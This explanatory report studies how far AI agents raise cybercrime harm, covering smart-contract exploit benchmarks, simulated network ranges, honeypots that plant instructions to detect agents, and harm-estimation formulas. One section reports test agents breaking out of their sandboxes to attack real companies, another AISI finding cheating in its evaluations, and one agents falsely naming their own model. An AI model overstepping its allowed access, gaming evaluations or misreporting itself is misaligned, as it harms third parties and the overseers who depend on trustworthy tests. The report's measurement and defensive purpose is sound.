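The experiments described so far involved people, either as attackers with an AI assistant or as recipients of a message. Researchers can also give an AI agent a target and a goal and leave it to work alone, as RAND did in its follow-up with Claude Code. The result shows what someone could do with only the intention to attack and some money to run the agent. Such a person would almost never succeed without AI, so the agent's success rate is roughly their uplift on that task. A skilled thief might have managed the same attack without AI, in which case the uplift is much smaller. These tests don't measure how many people intend to carry out attacks or how criminals actually use agents.

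### Stealing from a copy of the blockchain

Smart contracts suit this kind of test because researchers can copy a blockchain from just before a real theft, let an agent attack the copy and measure how much it steals. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme with Anthropic, published a benchmark of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten AI models exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

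Those thefts were public, so the models may have read about them in training. The researchers also looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of them (56%), for at most $4.6 million. The success rate didn't fall, which suggests that the models weren't just remembering the thefts. But the average amount taken per contract in the test fell from about $1.4 million to $135,000, presumably because the older set included much larger thefts.

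Xiao and colleagues also ran two agents on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The cheaper agent cost $3,476 to run, or $1.22 per contract, which leaves a profit of $218. That is a poor return for a thief, but it could improve quickly because most of the cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Finding four flaws of the same average value for the same money would have raised the profit to about $3,900.

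Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a thief independently exploited it and took about $1,000. A criminal using an agent could have exploited it first, but that would have changed who stole the money more than how much the victims lost.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a set of 117 flaws from 40 audits, most of them public competitions to find mistakes in a contract's code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at carrying out attacks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The attacks ran on a clean test blockchain instead of a copy of a real one, and OpenAI warns that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny and may be harder to rob.

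OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench and concluded that at least four of the flaws listed as serious in the benchmark were not real, because the attacks described would fail. It also pointed out that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. OpenZeppelin was developing its own AI security tools, but the benchmark is public, so others can check its objections.

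### No thefts out of 22, then 12 out of 12

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, so none of the models could have memorized them from training. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade (65%). But when five agents each tried to carry out all 22 thefts, none of them made a profit on any theft.

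Older models can't be the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 contracts newer than its training data in the Anthropic benchmark, and Peng and colleagues tested its successor. The set-up probably mattered more. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents up to eight attempts at each contract and a million coins to start with, whereas the agents in the later test had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. (They did have longer, with six hours per theft instead of one.)

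Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reran the Anthropic benchmark in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), using 12 thefts from after 1 January, again newer than any model's training data. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, while the next best model took about $20 million. The agents again had eight attempts, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview would have succeeded under the stricter conditions.

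In June, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger set of 541 past thefts. Agents attempted 200 of them, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million at a running cost of $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took $44.7 million at 37 cents per case. The researchers told the agents the location and type of each flaw. In a separate test where agents had to work out that information themselves, the best score was 37.5%.

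Scores for carrying out thefts fell by only 2 to 6 points on cases from 2025 or later, which Huang and colleagues treat as newer than the models' training data. That cutoff seems too early, because Xiao and colleagues put the end of Claude Opus 4.5's training data at June 2025, and Huang and colleagues tested later Claude models. Some of the cases treated as new may therefore have been in the training data, which makes the small drop weaker evidence that the models can carry out thefts they didn't see in training.

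### What a simulated dollar is worth

The simulated total depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million in the Anthropic benchmark. In the test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took on average 44% and 43% of what the real thieves had taken in each case, but their totals were $57.4 million and $25.3 million. Comparing only the totals would make GPT-5.5 look more than twice as capable as GPT-5.4.

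The totals overstate what a thief could earn, because the researchers chose contracts known to have flaws. A real thief would also pay to search many contracts with nothing to steal. The agents started with a million coins, a large sum that a real thief would have to borrow or do without. Thieves had already robbed every contract in the sets of past thefts, mostly before AI agents could have helped much. Agents may therefore do little to improve the most skilled thieves' chances of success, though they could still help them rob more contracts in the same time.

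In other ways, the totals are too low. One of the two new flaws was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test but would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract's token had more liquidity. A thief can keep scanning and wait for a flaw to become more valuable. Xiao and colleagues also left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception, so their benchmark doesn't cover the large break-ins that cause most hack losses.

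Cheng and colleagues estimate that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's models has recently doubled every 0.7 months. This growth can't last long, because OpenAI estimates that smart contracts hold more than $100 billion, and $35 million doubling at that rate would pass $100 billion in about eight months. Mythos Preview had also exploited every contract in the test, so a better model could increase revenue only by taking more from each one.

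### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack. The agent starts inside the network, but this head start matters less because criminals can buy access to real networks from brokers.

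In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second range, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, AISI had built a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Because no weakness was planted, an agent can't succeed just by retracing the designers' intended path, so this result is better evidence about real networks than the April one. The NCSC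 responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

Some caution about scores is still reasonable, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A criminal could also use an unexpected way into a network, but not a shortcut that exists only because the network is a test.

AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make the length grow almost sixfold in a year.

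Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. The 4.7-month figure is therefore probably out of date, but AISI could not say whether the two models were the start of a new trend or a single jump, partly because the tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

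### Targets that fight back

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI warned that the ranges in its April tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

An agent can easily repeat an attempt, and one that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). But on a real network with a security team, the first attempt may alert defenders before the second begins, and the attacker may not get a third.

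*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI defenders to tests of attacking AI agents. Without defenders, the attacking agents had success rates of 41% to 100%. On a simulated military network of 15 machines, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack in 48 minutes, before the attacker had taken over any machine. On a simulated business network, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. The extra time would help a victim only if somebody used it, and compromising fewer machines would still be enough for a theft if one of them approved payments.

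The outcome depended heavily on how well the defenders could monitor the network. A small firm that keeps few records of activity on its machines would get much less from an AI defender, so the tests without defenders may reflect its situation fairly well. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also found that agents could complete some realistic attacks but were unreliable over a whole operation, and that they left warning signs when facing defences. Both studies came out months before the Zero Energy result, and newer agents may be more reliable or leave fewer warning signs.

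### When tests reached real companies

In 2026, several agents attacked real systems during tests, though no one had told them to. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, reports that in July, models from OpenAI got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, for hacking ability. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

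AISI also had an incident in July, while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the agents had open internet access and that the model developers' cyber safeguards were off. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions involving real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one software developer rejected malicious code submitted by an agent, and that AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

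AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These incidents partly answer the objection that agents succeed only against artificial targets. None was a crime committed by a user, and they don't provide a success rate. The 10 runs out of 122 show how often agents went beyond their task, not how often they would succeed against a target chosen by a criminal. Few criminals could run 700 agents at once, but a criminal would be trying to cause harm, while the testers intervened once they noticed what was happening.

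### From capability to crime

Most criminals can't use the strongest models in the form that AISI tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two configurations of its September model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Anthropic had offered the previous Mythos model only by invitation, for defensive work. A criminal with an ordinary account would therefore get less help than the tests suggest, unless the safeguards failed or the criminal stole an account with greater access.

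One company's restrictions also can't stop its competitors from developing similar capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had almost matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had unveiled the month before. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

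Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

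AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its result whether they would make such a large jump again. It also tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 with its American counterpart. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model trailed the leading closed models from the US. Cost is unlikely to hold criminals back for long. AISI estimated that, at the prices of the time, a full-length attempt at a range cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

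Access to AI tools doesn't help criminals who don't change how they work, and most forum members were slow to adopt the tools even when they could get them. Adoption may speed up as agents take less skill to operate.

A real thief must also be able to spend the money, which smart contract tests don't measure. In these tests, the agent succeeds when the balance in its simulated wallet goes up. In a real theft, the coins may be frozen, as much of the Binance money was, and launderers may take a cut. Cashing out is probably less of an obstacle for small thefts from obscure contracts, which may attract less attention and are the kind of theft agents have proved most capable of.

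## Telling AI-driven attacks from human ones

Investigators of a break-in usually have only the victim's records. In those records, an AI agent's commands can look like those of a person or a script (a program that runs a fixed series of steps). Scripts are the main complication because hackers automated much of their work long before language models existed, so evidence that nobody typed the commands doesn't show that AI chose them.

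The table lists six kinds of evidence that can help tell AI-driven attacks from human ones, ranked roughly by strength. A very good clue can still be worth more than a poor one of a higher-ranked kind.

| Evidence | What it can show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs that match the victim's records | Which steps AI carried out | A security test that the victim agreed to |
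| Files on the attacker's own machine | Which model and agent software the attacker had | Use of AI for something other than this attack |
| An attack program that calls a model | That AI took part while the attack was running | A professional tester's tool |
| Responses to a decoy built to detect agents | That the visitor reads text and acts on it | A curious person |
| Speed and working hours | That a machine sent the commands | An ordinary script |
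| Style of code or text | That AI probably wrote it | Copied code, or an honest developer's use of AI |

### Provider logs and attackers' machines

If an AI company's log shows an agent sending several hundred commands, and the victim's server received each one a second later, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation other than a security test, which the victim would know it had commissioned. The delay helps distinguish AI-driven attacks from AI-assisted ones. If a chatbot writes a program and a person runs it the next day, the log and the victim's records will also match, but the attack was only AI-assisted.

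Public cases rarely match an attacker's individual commands across two sets of records. Microsoft and Anthropic both described the thefts through hotel Wi-Fi, but publicly they matched only the method. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes closer. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, and both sides have records because OpenAI was running the agents. But that was a test that went wrong, and OpenAI had strong reasons to help work out what happened.

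An attacker's own machine can provide similar evidence, including for open-weight models, which leave no provider logs. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the attacker's model as DeepSeek after the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Session logs can be nearly as good as a provider's logs. Configuration files are weaker evidence because they show that somebody set up an agent, but not what the agent did.

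Even the name of the model needs some care. CyberScoop reports an accusation by Anthropic that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If that is true, a log that names DeepSeek could contain Claude's work. (There is no sign that this happened in the Unit 42 case.)

### Attack programs that call a model

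Some attack programs query a language model during the attack and act on its answers. An investigator who recovers such a program may find the prompts inside it. These prompts are good evidence that AI took part, and investigators can get them without the model provider's cooperation.

The clearest recent examples of AI-driven attacks involve agent programs that the attackers operate, rather than malware on a victim's computer. Groyz (2026), in *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, reports Google's finding that a suspected Chinese group used two such programs against a Japanese technology firm. One kept a running map of the target and switched between scanning tools on its own, while the other looked for weaknesses and checked them.

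Professional testers also use programs like these, so finding one doesn't prove a crime. A connection from the victim's network to an AI company is even weaker evidence, because a lot of ordinary office software now calls a model. A call to a model also doesn't show that the answer mattered, since the program could have asked for help with a task that doesn't need a model, such as listing the files in a folder.

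### Decoys that look for agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner puts online for attackers to break into. It does no real work, so almost nobody has a legitimate reason to log in.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers, to detect AI agents. They planted instructions in the text that the decoy showed to visitors. A script ignores such instructions, but a language model may follow them. A person may follow them too, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds.

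The decoy flagged eight possible agents in about three months. In one flagged session, the visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person playing along. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page listed a total of 14 possible agents, three of which had also passed the timing test.

Other decoys count attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by AI. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* describes one that posed as a server giving AI agents access to tools. About 1,000 sources reached it between May and July 2026, and 24 exploited it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a much larger network of decoys. Faisal's *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit flaws in AI software rose to 6.2 million in the third quarter of 2026,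 about nine times as many as in the first. Attempts against other technologies rose by 80%. AWS also described one visitor that it thought was probably an agent.

| Decoys | Visits counted | Agents identified |
|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov, about three months | 8,130,731 hacking attempts | 8 possible |
| Palisade Research, to December 2025 | 16,629,593 interactions | 14 possible, 3 of them confirmed |
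| OffSeq, May to July 2026 | About 1,000 sources | Not a test for agents |
| AWS, third quarter of 2026 | 6.2 million attempts against AI software | No count, one probable case described |

The share of attackers who used agents could be much larger than their share of interactions, because simple bots try the same target repeatedly. Palisade's 14 detections amount to one in every 1.2 million interactions. They came from seven addresses, while a single address elsewhere in the data made more than 156,000 attempts.

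The detector also makes errors in both directions. If it wrongly flagged just one visit in a million, it would produce about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 possible agents it found. It misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues found this approach generally unreliable against leading models. If only one agent in ten obeyed, 14 detections would mean about 140 agents, still fewer than one visit in 100,000. These figures suggest that agents made up a tiny part of the internet's background traffic in 2025. They don't cover 2026, when agents became much more popular with criminals, or attackers who choose their targets carefully and would never visit a random server.

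Pasquini and colleagues used decoys to identify which model an attacker was using. In laboratory attacks, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test with four kinds of agent software, they identified the software correctly in 92% of runs. Knowing the model could help investigators decide which company to ask for logs. An agent's own statements are less reliable. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name for its model.

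However, every attacker in these tests was an AI agent. The 90% is the accuracy at naming the model when the attacker is known to be one, and it doesn't measure how often the decoys would mistake a person or a script for a model. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with the choices of 47 human testers, and concluded that decoys still fool AI, but for quite different reasons than they fool people. Those differences might one day lead to a better test.

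### Speed and working hours

The visitor to AWS's honeypot carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. According to Faisal, AWS had only "moderate confidence" that it was an AI agent. AWS argued that a person would have needed much longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script would not normally know how to use them, but it conceded that a carefully written script could be just as fast. The headlines of Faisal's article, Boero's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) and 林's *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (2026) nevertheless all describe the visitor as an AI agent without qualification.

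The time between actions is more informative than the total time. The visitor took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or one about every eight seconds, which is slow for a script but quick for a person who has to read each result. That pace fits well with a model that thinks between steps. But within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, the visitor also picked out the tool that returned credentials. That is fast even for a language model and looks more like a script searching for a keyword.

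The visitor also tried five ways of moving data out of the decoy, switching to another when one failed. This is better evidence of an AI than speed is, though a script could also switch methods if its author had listed all five in advance. A response to a detail that no programmer could have foreseen would be more convincing.

An attacker's speed and the name it gives itself can wrongly suggest that it is an AI. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) described an ordinary script that stole 53 decoy credentials over six days in August and September 2026 and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. The script also pretended to be the web crawlers of several well-known AI companies.

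Automation is also very common. In *Ghost Without Shell*, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) ran 11 decoys for 15 days and recorded 177,622 logged-in sessions. In 99.23% of them, the visitor sent commands without opening an interactive shell, where a person would type. Reworr and Volkov found that most of the bots visiting their decoy responded in under 1.7 seconds, so their timing test can separate agents from people but not from scripts.

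Activity around the clock has the same weakness. Anthropic found that the Chinese-speaking group's search for software flaws kept running while its operators were away. But a scheduled script would do the same, and a gang with members in several time zones could also be active at all hours. Regular breaks may be more useful evidence. If an intruder stops for lunch and goes quiet every night, a person is probably involved in most of the steps, even if only to approve them.

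### Style of code and text

In November 2025, an attacker gained full control of a company's cloud systems in under ten minutes. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, states that the attacker used language models throughout. According to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, the security company Sysdig investigated and saw signs of AI use in the attacker's code, which included invented account numbers and referred to online code collections that did not exist.

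References to things that don't exist are much better clues than neat comments or a polished style, because models often make up plausible references, while a programmer has little reason to point a program at something that isn't there. They still show only that AI wrote some of the code. The attacker could have had a chatbot write it weeks earlier, or copied it from someone else who had. Sysdig called the attack AI-assisted, which seems about right. The headline of Groyz's article, which appears to be about the same break-in, attributes the attack to "AI agents", but the style of the code can't show that agents carried it out.

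AI-written code in an attack is becoming weaker evidence that the attacker used AI, because honest developers are using AI more and criminals can copy their code. Detectors of AI-written email face a similar problem.

### How much a clue is worth

A clue's value depends on how much more often it appears in AI-driven attacks than in others. Suppose a security company handles 100 intrusions, of which AI agents drove 20 and scripts drove 80. Before the company looks at any evidence, the odds that a given intrusion was AI-driven are 1 to 4 (a 20% probability).

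Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks are AI-driven and the other 80 are scripted, and that machine-speed activity appears in 90% of the AI-driven attacks and 60% of the scripted ones. Then 18 AI-driven attacks and 48 scripted ones are fast, so 27% of the fast attacks (18 of 66) are AI-driven. Observing machine-speed activity therefore raises the probability that an attack is AI-driven by only 7 percentage points, from 20% to 27%.

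The general rule is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two percentages, called the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 1.5 (90 ÷ 60), so starting odds of 1/4 become 0.375 to 1, a probability of 27%. Suppose instead that investigators find a match in a provider's logs for half of AI-driven attacks, and wrongly think they have found one for 1% of scripted attacks. A match is then 50 times as likely for an AI-driven attack as for a scripted one, so finding one raises the same starting odds to 12.5 to 1, a probability of 93%.

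| Finding (invented numbers) | AI-driven attacks | Scripted attacks | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine speed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| No machine speed | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Log match | 50% | 1% | 50 | 93% |
| No log match | 50% | 99% | 0.51 | 11% |

In this example, slow activity is more informative than fast activity because agents are rarely slow. It cuts the probability that the attack was AI-driven by more than two thirds. A missing log match is much less informative than a match, since half of the AI-driven attacks don't produce a match. The attacker may have used an open-weight model, or a model from a company that investigators didn't ask. If the attacker also wiped the victim's machines, as happened at Binance, investigators can learn very little from a lack of AI traces there.

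A second clue doesn't always add evidence. Suppose that round-the-clock activity, like speed, has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios would raise the probability from 20% to 36%. But both clues come from automation, and if every fast attack also runs round the clock, the probability stays at the 27% given by speed alone.

The starting odds that an agent was involved matter as much as the clue. If agents drove only one intrusion in 1,000, the same log match would raise the probability to about 5%, and most matches would come from intrusions that agents did not drive. A trace that would be persuasive at a company under attack by a group known to use agents is therefore nearly worthless on a decoy that gets millions of visits from bots. A second-by-second match of several hundred commands would have a likelihood ratio far above 50 and could overcome even those odds.

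The real percentages are mostly unknown. To estimate them, investigators need a set of intrusions whose cause they already know. Decoys can supply many scripted intrusions, but well-documented AI-driven ones, like the attack on Hugging Face, are still scarce. Agents running a test may also behave differently from agents working for a thief.

### Who was behind it

Investigators who have established that an agent carried out an attack still need to find the person responsible, and AI makes this harder.

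CyberScoop explains that for decades investigators treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs. Anthropic claims that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal", citing cases such as the lone hacktivist GTG-50029 and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

AI could make sophistication a weaker clue that a state was behind an attack. Suppose 60% of state attacks used to look sophisticated, compared with 5% of attacks by lone criminals. Sophistication would then have been 12 times as likely in a state attack as in a lone criminal's. If AI raises the criminals' share to 30%, the ratio drops to 2, so sophistication still points to a state, but much less strongly. It was never conclusive, because criminals could always buy good tools. Investigators can still consider what the attackers wanted. Anthropic linked its Russian case to the state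 partly through the choice of targets, which included Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

Stolen AI keys cause a different problem, because the provider's logs record the thief's activity under the owner's name. A key lets a program use a model at the owner's expense. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one of three things a thief gains, along with computing power and something to sell. Provider logs are the best evidence of what AI did, but in these cases they can implicate the wrong person. The owner may be another victim who doesn't learn of the theft until the bill arrives or the police call.

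Attackers also hijack AI systems, in addition to using stolen keys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who set up a hacking agent on somebody else's hijacked AI system and aimed it at third parties. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy AI server and watched an attacker steal its credentials and try to misuse its agent. A victim who traces such an attack to its source finds the owner of a badly protected server instead of the attacker.

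Resellers also make it harder to tell which model a criminal used. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and also stole the customers' Anthropic logins. A criminal who bought this service could confess to using Claude and believe it was true, but Anthropic would have no record of the requests.

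A single theft can also involve unrelated intruders. In RAND's tests, one AI model built on another's progress, and Sperisen and colleagues warned that this could complicate attribution. Suppose a person breaks into a company in June and leaves a backdoor, and in July another criminal's AI agent finds it and steals the customer database. The July records would show the agent getting in within minutes, so an investigator who missed the June break-in would wrongly credit AI with breaking in, the hardest step.

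### Proof of AI use is not proof of uplift

Even a perfect log match doesn't show whether the attack would have succeeded without AI.

If the visitor to the AWS decoy was an agent, then AI found a set of credentials and tried them within ten seconds. The script that hrbrmstr caught tried its stolen credentials just as quickly without AI. So even if we were certain that AI did the work, its uplift in speed over a good script was about zero for that step. The agent may have been much more useful later, when it had to work with unfamiliar tools. But according to Faisal, AWS also noted that attackers were still exploiting long-standing weaknesses, such as exposed credentials and badly configured services, which people and scripts can exploit too.

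A seized machine is probably the best source of further evidence. Besides showing that the attacker used an AI agent, it may hold records of attacks from before the attacker had one. If the same person once took three weeks for each break-in and now takes two days against similar targets, the difference is a first estimate of what AI added. An AI provider's logs can't provide this comparison because they start on the day the attacker opened the account.

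## Calculating uplift in harm

Trials measure how often attacks succeed, provider logs can show how many attempts people make, and complaints to the police give the loss per victim. To turn such findings into an estimate of harm, researchers multiply four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

"Expected" here means the average if the same year were repeated many times. The table applies the formula to an invented group of criminals.

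| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker in a year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm | $1 million | $2.25 million | 2.25 |

A trial that measured only success rates would show an uplift of 1.25. Applying that ratio to the original $1 million would give an added harm of $250,000, a fifth of the true $1.25 million. In this example, the extra attempts multiply harm by 1.5, as much as the other two changes combined (1.2 × 1.25).

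Errors in the formula's inputs compound. Overestimating all four factors by 20% roughly doubles the result (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The factors also affect each other. For example, if the 20 newcomers are beginners who succeed 1% of the time, they add three successful attacks instead of seven or eight, and the total falls to about $2.03 million.

### Double counting

Those 20 newcomers may have switched from other crimes. If each gave up a fraud that cost victims $10,000 a year, harm elsewhere fell by $200,000, and AI added $1.05 million in harm rather than $1.25 million.

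A study can also overstate the added harm when criminals change targets. Suppose a gang used to steal $50,000 from each of 20 small firms, or $1 million in total, and now uses AI to steal $1.5 million from one large firm instead. A study of large firms would record $1.5 million in new losses, but total harm would have risen by only $500,000.

Adding up separate estimates for different crimes can also count one loss twice. For example, a broker might steal a password and sell it to a ransomware gang, whose attack then costs the victim $100,000. Estimates of the harm from brokers and from ransomware should each include that loss, but the total should count it only once.

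### The December 2025 risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-factor formula to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates the yearly losses from each with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that could solve every task in two standard hacking tests. To get the chance of success, it splits each attack into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and multiplies the chances of completing each step.

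No data link a model's test score to the number or success of real attacks, so the researchers asked for estimates. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi survey, in which people give their estimates and reasons separately, discuss them as a group and then revise them. The survey covered one scenario, ransomware against a small company, and each expert had to supply 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

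The AI of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and most of all in amateur phishing. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalized emails and gather information about targets. That is plausible, and it fits the phishing experiments, where AI made each message much cheaper. But the uplift in amateur phishing, the largest in the study, has some of the weakest support, because neither hacking test covers social engineering. The simulated experts had to guess how well a model deceives people from how well it solves hacking problems.

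Attempts per attacker were never the biggest contributor to the change, unlike in the invented example. The simulated experts predicted that making more attempts would raise attackers' risk of arrest or require infrastructure they lacked. This prediction may already be too cautious, given that Anthropic later described one person attacking about 30 AI companies in four days.

Expected losses fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Some individual steps, including getting into the victim's network, also became less likely to succeed in scenarios where total expected losses rose. The simulated experts explained that AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them, which is consistent with Anthropic's reports of Claude inventing passwords.

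However, Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. If an attack normally costs the victim $10,000 but one time in ten costs $1 million, the average loss is $109,000. A simulated expert who estimates the loss with AI at "about $50,000, give or take a little" has raised the estimate of the usual loss fivefold but cut the average by more than half. The researchers saw the range of estimated losses narrow in this way in their results, so the negative totals are poor evidence that AI hinders spies.

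### How far apart the estimates were

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both humans and simulated experts estimated. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of completing each step were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the increase in losses that the humans expected could be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected.

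The human experts also disagreed with each other. A few very high estimates pulled their average above the middle half of the results. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts agreed more closely, but one language model simulated all five, so their agreement isn't very reassuring.

One objection is that the inputs are opinions, and the mathematics can't turn them into measurements. Murray and colleagues largely accept this and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. That is an advantage over a report that calls the risk "significant", though it doesn't show which expert is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that experts struggle to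 make informed judgements without data to calibrate them. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts and shares some authors with the nine models.

The nine models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

### An estimate for all cybercrime

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate that harm would rise by $67.9 billion a year, from a baseline of $500 billion, if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

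The result is less precise than its decimal point suggests. The $500 billion baseline is another group's estimate, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added harm is proportional to the baseline, so that range alone would put it between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The researchers chose the other inputs as illustrations. The baseline estimate also dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI, so it may not describe a world without AI.

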